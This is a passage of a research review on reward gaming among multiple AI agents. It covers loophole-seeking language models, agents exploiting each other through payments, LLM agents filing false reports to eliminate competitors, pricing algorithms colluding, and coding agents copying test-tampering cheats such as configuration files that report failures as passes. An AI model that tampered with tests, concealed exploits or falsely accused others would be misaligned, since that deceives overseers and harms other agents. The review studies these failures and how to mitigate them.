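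Alternating between high and low income reduces an agent's total tax when the tax rate is lower on higher income. In a constructed example, an agent pays 50% on its first 50 coins in each period and 20% on anything above that. It pays 50 coins in total if it earns 50 in each of two periods, but only 25 + 10 = 35 if it earns 100 in one period and nothing in the other. With the two rates reversed, the agent pays 20 coins on the steady income and 35 on the alternating one. The researchers saw agents alternate under two tax systems that they describe as having lower top rates.

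They observed this in training, but a tax on income differs from a penalty on harm. Earning money isn't harmful in itself, and the other agents lose only because there is less revenue to share. Each agent can also shift its income on its own. The researchers' tax policy still achieved a better balance of equality and productivity than the three alternatives they tested.

The timing of electricity use matters more when many agents respond to the same signal. *Continuous Multiagent Control using Collective Behavior Entropy for Large-Scale Home Energy Management* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) simulated 200 households with home batteries and electric cars. Electricity was cheaper from midnight to 8 a.m. Under a simple rule that charged each car as soon as it was available, the average daily peak was about 1,360 kilowatts. The learners with the lowest bills cut total costs by about three quarters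 compared with this rule, but their peak was higher, at about 1,433 kilowatts, because the cars all charged at high rates just after midnight.

The researchers compared two shaping terms that were meant to prevent this. One, from earlier work, gave each household a bonus for unpredictable behaviour so that the cars would charge at different times. It reduced the peak of one group of learners from about 1,360 to 1,195 kilowatts, but created another peak between 4 and 6 a.m. Sun and colleagues explain that households could earn more of the bonus by discharging their cars during the cheap hours. The cars then had to recharge to at least 90% before they left at 7 a.m.

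The other term, which the researchers designed themselves, penalised households that charged at close to the maximum rate at the same time as the rest of the group. It reduced the peak from about 1,433 to 876 kilowatts and increased costs by about a tenth. This penalty targets the group's behaviour, which causes the peak, while the bonus for unpredictability rewards each household separately.

These results are among the most direct evidence of displacement because they were observed in training and involve actual shaping terms. However, all the households shared one learned policy, which may have made them more likely to act together than separate learners. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a household might lower its own bill by departing from the learned strategy and adding to the peak.

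A similar system with separate learners had a smaller problem. In *MARL-iDR* (2023), van Tilburg, Siebert and Cremer trained 25 household agents together with an agent that paid them to use less electricity. A household earned money for using less than usual but lost nothing for using more. On one day in July, the payments stopped shortly after 7 p.m. and the households turned on the appliances they had delayed. This created a second peak of 90.7 kilowatts, above the target but below the original peak of 102.7.

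The payments still lowered the average daily peak in July from about 86 to 74 kilowatts and cut consumption above the target by 89%. The researchers attribute the second peak to the paying agent, which couldn't detect whether the main peak had already passed and so offered no payments to prevent another.

Ordinary controllers can also cause a new peak in demand, so a peak alone does not prove that agents have learned to exploit a reward. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) reports this effect in real heat pumps. Demand rebounded to 64.8 kilowatts when the researchers lifted a limit on all the pumps at once, but stayed below 32.6 kilowatts when they released the pumps one after another.

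### Closing loopholes one at a time

Written rules have gaps too, and a designer who closes one may push a learner towards the next. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this in 72 simulated settings with rules on areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They based 32 of the settings on real regulations, removing amendments that had closed known loopholes, and invented the other 40.

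The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write plans that would score well under the rules. A second language model simulated the outcome of each plan and scored it. The instructions did not tell the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the researchers added a patch, a new rule that prohibited the exploit. Plans that broke a patch earned no reward.

In the settings based on real regulations, the trained model found loopholes that matched 61% of the removed amendments, compared with 54% for the same model without training, given the same number of attempts. About 91% of the trained model's strategies matched a removed amendment. Training had less effect in the invented settings, where at least one method without training found slightly or considerably more of the planted loopholes.

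One setting rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model's plan included buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover, which can cost less than a direct ticket. It recommended taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final stop. To avoid a penalty for exploiting this fare loophole, it also advised against linking the booking to a frequent-flyer account, which the airline could suspend.

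When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. Similarly, in the lawn example, increasing the penalty has no effect once the robot has stopped crossing the lawn.

These experiments trained one model at a time, so they are evidence about displacement but not about how several learners produce it together. They also depend on language models to simulate the consequences and to label which strategies match an amendment. In a check of 100 of these labels, 93 agreed with the human verdict.

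Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings. The model kept finding new loopholes, which is displacement. In some later plans it reused an old exploit but reworded it to look more compliant, which is closer to avoiding a trigger. The researchers attribute the reworded plans to the patches, many of which prohibited the visible form of an exploit and left the underlying mechanism intact. More generally, penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to conceal it.

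## What happens when agents hand out the penalties themselves?

In most cases so far, the designer wrote the bonuses and penalties and the agents worked around them. Some systems instead let agents reward or punish one another, as the fining beam does in Cleanup and Harvest. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every harmful act, because agents can respond to what they see. But each agent's shaping term now depends on the choices of other agents, which can use penalties to serve their own interests.

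### Learned payments

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, trained agents to pay each other. Besides its policy, each agent has a neural network that takes in what the agent sees and what the others do, and sets a payment to each of them between zero and a fixed maximum. Agent j learns its policy from

R_j + Σ p_ij

where R_j is its task reward, p_ij is the payment from agent i, and the sum runs over all the other agents.

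An agent that rewards others can't tell within an episode whether a reward worked, because the recipient changes its behaviour only after learning from it. So during training, the agents play one episode with these rewards, update their policies, and play another with the new policies. Each giver works out how giving different rewards in the first episode would have changed the others' updates and, through them, its own task reward in the second. It then adjusts the rewards it gives to increase that task reward, minus a deduction for the amount it gave.

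In a game called Escape Room, an agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 point for going to the lever, or for going to the door while it is shut. Two ordinary learners never solved this game, while two agents that learned to reward each other came close to the best possible total of 9. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Together they collected more apples than agents with Hughes and colleagues' inequality penalty.

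Payments did not always go to agents that did useful work. Late in the Cleanup training, Yang and colleagues tested a paying agent with a scripted partner that fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and the agent paid it anyway. They suggest that the payer had "forgotten" the difference between hitting and missing because its real partner had long since stopped missing. A partner that discovered this could collect payments without cleaning anything, although none did in these experiments.

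Payments can also support an unequal arrangement. In Yang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the other loses nothing. Two paying agents learned to cooperate, but when the researchers paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner, the payer defected and its partner cooperated. If the payer gave its partner 1.5 per round, for example, each would lose 1.5, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. The partner would gain only as long as the payments continued. Yang and colleagues left open how to prevent an agent from using payments to exploit others.

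### Exploitation through payments

Chelărescu's master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), defines an agent as exploited if its task reward and the payments it receives total less than it would have earned by learning without payments.

Chelărescu trained the same kind of agents in Escape Room but lowered the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1. Without payments, both agents learned to stay where they were and earned 0. With payments, one learned to pull the lever for the other. The payer then stopped paying, and its partner kept pulling the lever at a loss. The payer's objective encourages this outcome because it subtracts every payment and rewards the payer only for the effect on its partner's behaviour.

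When Chelărescu let the agents reject payments, both the exploitation and the cooperation stopped, and the agents went back to staying put. The test left little room for a fair deal, because the agent that pulls the lever loses 1 and the one that leaves gains 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 makes both better off than doing nothing. With the original reward of 10, any payment between 1 and 10 would work, and agents that can refuse might find one more easily.

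In Cleanup, the agent that collected apples and gave its partner reward for cleaning ended with about −60, worse than the 5 or so that independent learners each earned. Its partner ended with about 100. Whenever the first agent tried to give less, its partner stopped cooperating.

These agents learned to exploit each other without being instructed to. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) instead programmed one simulated robot to manipulate the rewards that robots give each other, so their results show what manipulation is possible but not whether agents would learn it. A robot that ignored the rewards its teammates gave it and pursued only its own task reward consistently earned more than they did. In Escape Room, this also helped the team, which found the best solution in 25% to 37.5% fewer episodes. But when the robot gave its teammates large rewards regardless of what they did,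 they had no reason to learn the task and almost never completed it. A robot that refused to do its part ruined the task only when the team had no spare robot to replace it.

### False reports against competitors

An agent that makes a payment gives something up, but an agent that reports a competitor for breaking the rules may lose nothing, and the report may remove the competitor altogether.

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had already let language models punish and reward one another in games where each decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Models trained to reason at length turned out to be less cooperative. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, asked whether agents would abuse the power to punish, and tested this in three simulated environments:

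- In social media marketing, each agent writes posts to advertise a product. Each of 64 simulated users votes for at most one post per round, and an agent's reward is its number of votes.
- In the chatbot competition, pairs of agents answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner gets 1.
- In the fishery, each agent takes up to 100 fish per round from a shared lake that starts with 3,000, and its reward is its catch. The fishery closes for good if fewer than 100 fish remain.

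Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules for each environment from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Any agent can report another for breaking them. In the simplest system, called "Naive", a single report immediately removes the reported agent from the game, and it earns nothing from then on.

Half the agents in each run were good and half bad. To make the bad agents, the researchers fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing, fishing or reporting. They fine-tuned the good agents on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they made agents bad with prompts that ranged from an order to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to abuse the reports. They ran each setting with eight random seeds, for up to 15 rounds per run.

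The agents were not retrained during the game. They adapted only to the feedback in their prompts, which included their own actions and results from the last five rounds. The study therefore shows how language models behave in a related setting, but not what several learners would discover if training rewarded them for successful reports.

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones in all three environments. In marketing and the chatbot competition, they also filed many false reports, and Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents stated their motive in their written reasoning, including one that reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

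Two details of the method may exaggerate the abuse. A separate language model decided which agents had broken the rules, and it missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a stronger judge identified, so some reports counted as false may have been accurate. Because agents in early trials rarely filed reports, the chatbot prompt also told every agent to think about its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent deserved a report. That may have led agents to connect reporting with their rank, though good agents received the same prompt and filed a much smaller share of false reports.

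The agents did not seem to calculate their gains closely. With 16 marketing agents and 64 votes, the average agent gets 4 votes, and removing one competitor raises this to about 4.27. With 64 agents, the average rises only from 1 to about 1.02. The gain is about 17 times smaller, but bad agents filed false reports at about the same rate in both cases. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust, or may file false reports whenever it brings any advantage.

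### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported agents that had broken the rules. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest. An agent that overfishes reduces everyone else's future catch, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report it. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not.

Overfishing can empty the lake quickly. The fish population grows by at most 225 per round, so 20 agents can each take about 11 fish per round indefinitely. If each takes 100, they leave 1,000 of the 3,000 fish after the first harvest. These grow to 1,200, and the agents catch all of them in the next round.

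Self-interest explains why agents would report the heaviest fishers first, but not why they would spare the others. Removing an agent that takes 11 fish still leaves 11 more for everyone else, and agents lose nothing by reporting. Agents that the researchers had prompted to win at all costs did report indiscriminately, and the fishery runs ended within three rounds because most of the agents had been removed. The fine-tuned agents may have been more accurate partly because they could see exactly how much everyone caught, and a catch of 100 fish is easier to recognise than a deceptive advertisement.

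### Checking reports and keeping score

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make the reports harder to abuse. In the system they call "Checked", a small language model examines the target's last three rounds and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. This reduces the damage, but a false reporter can try again in the next round without penalty.

"Backfire" removes the reporter if the check doesn't confirm the report. This deters false reports but punishes an honest mistake as severely as deliberate abuse. The small model also makes mistakes, so an agent may be removed for an accurate report.

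"RepVote" keeps a reliability score for each agent, based on its whole history of checked reports. With v confirmed reports and f rejected ones, the score is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the system checks the target once the total reaches 2/3. It then updates the scores of everyone who reported the target and resets the total. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check. An agent with one rejected report has a score of 1/2, so its report can't trigger a check without at least one other.

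An agent can restore its score by filing two accurate reports for every false one. A third of its reports can therefore be false without any lasting loss of influence. The final system, "EscRepVote", closes this gap by making each false report count for more than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, so the score becomes

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3·f(f + 1)/2)

The difference grows quickly:

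| False reports | RepVote score with no accurate reports | EscRepVote score with no accurate reports | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3, RepVote | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports could make 100 of them false under RepVote and still finish with its original score. Under EscRepVote, it could make only nine false. A fixed penalty three times as large as RepVote's would allow 42.

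The scores affect how often the system checks an agent, not the result of the check. Fewer checks still protect good agents, because every check is another chance for the small model to make a mistake. Suppose it confirms 10% of false reports. An agent checked ten times then has a 65% chance of removal, compared with 19% for one checked twice.

### How well the remedy worked

At the same rate of correct removals, Ye and Steinhardt's best system removed half as many good agents as Naive. They summarise each system's performance over a whole run with a score that compares correct and false removals, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. For the fine-tuned agents, the scores were:

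| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. But in the chatbot competition with agents explicitly told to abuse the reports, it scored only 1.83, while Backfire scored 6.83. Those agents filed so many false reports that removing agents for false reports was an efficient way to catch them. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. It only reduces the agent's influence and relies on others to report the agent when it breaks the rules.

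The bad agents also had little chance to learn how to defeat these systems. Their prompts told them that a report might lead to a ban, and they saw who had been banned, but not whose reports the system had checked or rejected. This made it hard for them to adapt, as it was for Garra's sellers, which didn't know that a regulator existed. An agent trained over many games might learn to build up its score with accurate reports and then use that score against a strong competitor. It might also learn to write reports that mislead the small model, an attack that Ye and Steinhardt did not test.

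### One abuser or many?

Most of this abuse came from agents acting on their own. Under Naive, one false report is enough to remove a competitor, so a bad agent gains whether or not others file false reports too. Having many such agents makes the damage worse, but each exploits the same weakness separately.

There were a few exceptions. In the marketing environment, some bad agents privately asked others to report a third agent, or threatened competitors directly. In the fishery, some proposed secret agreements to overfish, or threatened to report others to gain leverage. Ye and Steinhardt describe such attempts as rare and give examples of the messages, but no evidence that anyone went along with them. The examples therefore show only that the models can propose a joint attack, not that they can form a coalition that works.

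Reliability scores weaken the individual attack but could give discredited agents a reason to cooperate. Under EscRepVote, an agent with one false report has a score of 1/3 and can no longer trigger a check alone, but two such agents can if they report the same target. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their mathematical analysis doesn't cover coordinated attacks.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens once alliances exist. In its simulated academic conferences, agents review their competitors' papers and can sabotage them with unfairly low scores. If this knocks out a paper that would have been accepted, a rejected paper takes its place, but the saboteur can't choose which one. Suppose 100 rejected papers have an equal chance and two are the saboteur's. The saboteur then gains 0.02 accepted papers on average. If it belongs to a ring of five agents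 with two rejected papers each and cares about the whole ring, the gain is 0.10, for the same risk of being caught.

Li and colleagues ran conferences of 50 language-model agents, including two rings of five that they had set up in advance. Ring members using a DeepSeek model sabotaged outsiders at 75% to 80% of opportunities, compared with 12% to 20% for agents outside the rings. With a Qwen model, the figures were 30% to 32% and 11% to 13%. When the researchers told ring members to count only their own papers, which removed the larger gain from belonging to a ring, DeepSeek members still sabotaged outsiders 39% of the time, compared with 12% for the others. Being in a group therefore seems to make these models more hostile to outsiders, beyond what their goal rewards. These agents were not retrained during the game either.

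Agents can also abuse penalties collectively without forming an alliance. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which agents rate each other after every interaction. Some agents were scripted to give everyone the lowest possible rating. While these agents were a minority, they did almost no harm to the reputations of honest agents. As their number approached that of the honest raters, the system began to misclassify nearly all honest agents as untrustworthy.

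A simple average shows why the change is so abrupt. If honest raters give a good agent 1 and slanderers give it 0, the agent's average equals the share of honest ratings. With a passing mark of 0.5, it passes at 51% and fails at 49%, so a slanderer's rating does damage only if enough others slander too. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents made up half the population and could have overwhelmed a system of this kind. EscRepVote is less vulnerable to a false majority because a separate model judges each report.

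## Are the agents gaming together or only side by side?

Several agents can exploit the same reward without depending on each other. In independent gaming, each agent finds the flaw on its own and would exploit it whatever the others did. In copied gaming, one agent finds the flaw and others copy its behaviour after seeing it. In interdependent gaming, the behaviour earns a reward only because others take part, as with the two warehouse robots that earn a bonus for waiting together at a handover point. The behaviour may look the same in all three cases, but removing one agent would stop the robots from waiting and would have no effect on independent gaming.

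With two agents, a pair of comparisons separates independent from interdependent gaming. Let u(x, y) be an agent's reward when it does x and its partner does y, where each either games the reward (G) or does the task (T). By gaming, the agent gains

u(G, T) − u(T, T) if its partner does the task, and

u(G, G) − u(T, G) if its partner games too.

If a robot collects a bonus by taking down and reshelving its own parcel, both gains are positive and about equal. For the robots at the handover point, with a weight of 0.5, the gains are 0 − 1 = −1 and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Copied gaming can have the same payoffs as independent gaming, so these comparisons can't distinguish the two. That depends on whether the agent would have found the trick without seeing another agent use it.

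### Three tests

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can experiment on the agents instead. The expected results are:

| Test | Independent gaming | Copied gaming | Interdependent gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train or run the agent alone | It games | It rarely games until it sees the trick | It can't game, or gains nothing by it |
| Give it a partner that doesn't game | It keeps gaming | It keeps gaming once it knows the trick | It stops, or loses by continuing |
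| Force one agent to stop gaming | The others carry on | The others carry on | The others lose reward or change their behaviour |

Each test can mislead. A football-playing agent can't pass without teammates, so running it alone changes the task as well as removing the other agents. An agent with a new partner may fail because the partner leads it into situations it never met in training. When one agent deviates, the others may react in a way that looks like punishment but has nothing to do with deterrence.

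It also matters which agent benefits and whether its gain depends on another agent. In SPELL, a self-play system for language models, the responder gained because the verifier accepted every answer, but the verifier would have scored just as well with any responder, so the verifier was gaming independently.

### Forcing a price cut

Economists have used forced deviations most thoroughly on pricing algorithms, a related setting that has no shaping penalties. They disagree about whether two sellers keep prices high because each would punish the other for undercutting.

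Calvano and colleagues argue that the agents are gaming together. When the researchers forced one of two sellers to cut its price from 1.78, the other cut its own by about 13% in response, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average. In more than 95% of cases, a cut to the price with the highest short-run profit did not increase discounted profits.

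After a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further. Calvano and colleagues consider this hard to explain as a simple drift back to a resting point. They also tested sellers for which punishment could not work. Sellers with no memory of past prices learned prices only slightly above the competitive level. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the sellers captured 16% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, down from more than 80%.

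Other researchers have built on this reading. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports that Q-learners trained against themselves learned to punish a deviation for one period and then cooperate again. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers learn a "grim trigger", a strategy that charges the competitive price forever after any deviation. Calvano and colleagues never saw grim triggers in their experiments, probably because a seller that still experiments soon deviates by accident, which would trap both sellers at low prices. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned policies as an implicit code of punishments and proposes to dismantle that code instead of targeting high prices directly, which makes sense only if the punishments keep prices high.

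### An audit of the punishments

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market for two million periods each, then switched learning off to examine the finished policies. The original result held up. When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

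They then forced one seller to raise its price. In 960 pairs the rival again responded by cutting its price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. The reason is that in 914 pairs, prices ended up at the same point or in the same cycle from every possible starting position, so any disturbance led back to the old prices. Calvano and colleagues had found almost the same share of such sessions, 92%, and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. Even pairs with random, untrained policies returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took about 14 periods on average, compared with five for trained pairs.

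The audit also matched each agent with a scripted seller that started at a cooperative price and played a grim trigger strategy. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut this seller within four periods and lost its cooperation for good. When the researchers paired agents from different training runs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan for each agent against its own partner's fixed policy. Such a plan can deviate more than once and exploit any weakness in the partner's responses. These plans raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and only 124 agents had nothing to gain. The researchers conclude that prices stay high because agents stop experimenting before they discover profitable deviations.

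The two accounts are closer than they sound. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that the sellers' policies were rarely optimal away from their usual prices, and that new pairings cut the sellers' share of the profit gap from 85% to about 20%, although that share recovered as the sellers kept learning. Both teams agree that a single price cut followed by a return to normal is usually unprofitable. The audit's more profitable plan requires complete knowledge of a partner that never adapts, which a real seller wouldn't have.

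Some of the audit's tests are also weaker than they look. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule that punishes every departure from the usual prices, including increases, can still deter undercutting. The agents that undercut the grim trigger may have started from a price they had never settled on with their own partner, and so may have been following poorly trained parts of their policies. Their behaviour shows that they had no general ability to recognise a punisher, but their old partner's responses may still have affected them.

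When the researchers retrained five pairs for longer, until their policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Four of the five agents they tested still undercut the grim trigger.

Results from newer learners support both answers. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used neural networks that can choose any price within a range and learn in about 50,000 periods. A forced price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in those cases the rival consistently responded with lower prices. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices recovered after a small cut but settled near the competitive level after a large one. This response is more selective than in most of the audited pairs, where prices returned to a single resting point. But early in training, when prices were still close to competitive,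 cuts were unprofitable in 41% of tests, so an unprofitable cut doesn't prove collusion. Another algorithm that Frick tried captured more than 80% of the profit gap by charging high prices whatever its rival did.

Agents may come to collude through more than one mechanism. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) varied how often two Q-learning sellers changed their prices at the same moment. Sellers without memory colluded only when most of their changes coincided, which suggests that they had become synchronised and were not responding to each other's prices. Sellers that could see their rival's current price colluded even when the timing was independent. The researchers compared these sellers' reactions to price cuts with those of untrained sellers and found that the trained sellers had learned to punish and forgive.

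Both accounts imply that Q-learners with memory depend on each other to coordinate, since most of the coordination disappears when the partner changes. The accounts differ on whether a threat is needed to maintain it. The same distinction would apply to a football team that keeps passing to collect a bonus, where players could depend on each other for passes without any of them punishing a teammate who shoots.

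### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that can read each other's work can also pass on a trick that any of them could use alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session of a language model as an agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

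Most of the experiments used the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The agents that cheated in the first round therefore did so independently. Comparisons between teams and single agents can easily go wrong if their instructions differ.

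Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The labels clearly mattered, so permission is part of the explanation. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Seeing an accepted cheat therefore accounted for most of the effect, and its coming from a teammate added little. Showing a single agent the same record is a useful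 control for any claim that agents influence each other.

Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the rest. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating carried over more strongly within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an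 empty record.

These agents had fixed weights, so they changed their behaviour only in response to what they read. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents received no shaping term. The results show that a cheat can spread among deployed models, but they don't show that several learners would spread one during training.

### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

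In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) began with agents that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained open models on documents about testing software, then rewarded them for passing the tests on hard programming problems. The models learned to tamper with the tests, for example by adding a configuration file that reported failures as passes. They exploited a flaw in the tests, which supplied the main reward, and not the additional reward for laying out their reasoning in the right format.

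Fourteen models next read programs that these agents had written for other tasks, then wrote their own. Claude Opus 4.7 tampered with the tests in 52% of its submissions after reading three programs from one of the two cheating agents, and in 85% after reading ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. The cheat also spread through a shared memory and written plans. Llama-3.3-70B tampered on up to 41% of problems when it followed plans by a cheating agent, and on none when the planner was a clean version of the same model.

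Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat will become more common. Suppose that a small fraction x of the passing programs in circulation contain the cheat and that each new agent reads k of them. The chance that it sees one cheat is about kx. If it then copies the cheat with probability θ₁, each attempt adds about kxθ₁ cheating programs. Most agents see no cheat and solve the task honestly with probability u₀, which adds about u₀ honest programs per attempt. The fraction in the next round is therefore about R·x, where

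R = kθ₁/u₀

R is roughly the factor by which a cheat's share of programs changes each round, so the cheat spreads if R is above 1 and declines if R is below 1. In a constructed example, each agent reads five programs and, if one of them is a cheat, copies it 10% of the time. On easy tasks, which agents solve 80% of the time, R is 0.625, so a cheat found in 2% of programs falls to about 1.25% in the next round. On hard tasks, which they solve 20% of the time, R is 2.5, and the share rises to roughly 5%. The agents are no more willing to cheat on hard tasks, but they produce fewer honest solutions, so cheats make up a larger share of the programs.

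The experiments broadly fit this pattern. When clean agents learned from each other in a chain, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats over the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, however, several models kept cheating after the original source left the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat and the code comments justifying it both became more common along the chain. The formula assumes that θ₁ stays constant, but more persuasive comments could raise it as the cheat spreads.

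Each agent gains as much from tampering alone as it would in a group, but the group can still affect whether tampering lasts. If agents rarely discover how to tamper on their own, tampering survives in the population only as long as enough of them copy it from others.

### Failures that one total hides

Before testing whether agents depend on each other, a designer has to notice that something is wrong, and the group's total reward may not reveal it. Perolat and colleagues, whose agents learned to knock each other out of Harvest, used four measures of a group's behaviour. Gallego applies them to N agents with returns R_i over an episode of H steps:

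- Efficiency is the total return per step, Σ R_i/H.
- Equality is 1 − Σ|R_i − R_j|/(2N·Σ R_i), where the first sum covers every ordered pair of agents. It equals 1 when all returns are the same.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards. It is low when resources run out early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step. It falls when agents knock each other out.

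In a constructed version of Cleanup, ten agents play for 1,000 steps and each cleaner spends 40 points on cleaning. With two cleaners, the river clogs up and the apples run out halfway through. With six, apples grow throughout, but only the other four agents pick them.

| Measure | Two cleaners | Six cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Return of each harvester | 60 | 160 |
| Return of each cleaner | −40 | −40 |
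| Total return | 400 | 400 |
| Efficiency | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Equality | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Sustainability, harvesters only | 250 | 500 |
| Peace | 10 | 10 |

Both groups have the same total, although one needs more cleaners and the other needs fewer. Gallego calls this "feedback aliasing". Low sustainability is a sign of too little cleaning, and low equality is a sign of too much.

Gallego tested the idea with language models that wrote a program for all ten agents and revised it three times. In some runs, the models saw only the average reward after each attempt, while in others they also saw the four measures. In Cleanup, the measures raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and its average equality from 0.13 to 0.54, and its programs began to adjust the number of cleaners to the amount of waste. In Gathering, a simpler apple-picking game without this ambiguity, the measures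 made little difference to efficiency. This fits the explanation, but each average comes from only three runs, and the ranges for Gemini in Cleanup overlap. Because one program controlled all the agents, the experiment shows how the measures help a designer diagnose a problem, not how separate learners behave.

A designer looking for gaming should calculate these measures from the task reward alone. When the warehouse robots wait together, the bonus can make efficiency and equality look excellent even though their task reward is zero.

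The measures can also be falsified. In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat in the game. It wrote five programs that altered the game's internal data, for example by moving an agent directly onto apples. These attacks multiplied the cheating agent's reward by up to 59 and improved the group measures too.

### Manheim's classification

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an earlier way to sort failures among several agents. In Manheim's definition, a multi-agent failure occurs when an agent that could have done well behaves in a way that harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. There are five kinds:

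- In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- In coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible, for example by wasting money on bidding against each other.
- In adversarial optimisation, one agent exploits the gaps in another's model of the world.
- In input spoofing and filtering, an agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence from it.
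- In goal co-option, an agent tampers with the system that another runs on, such as its reward function.

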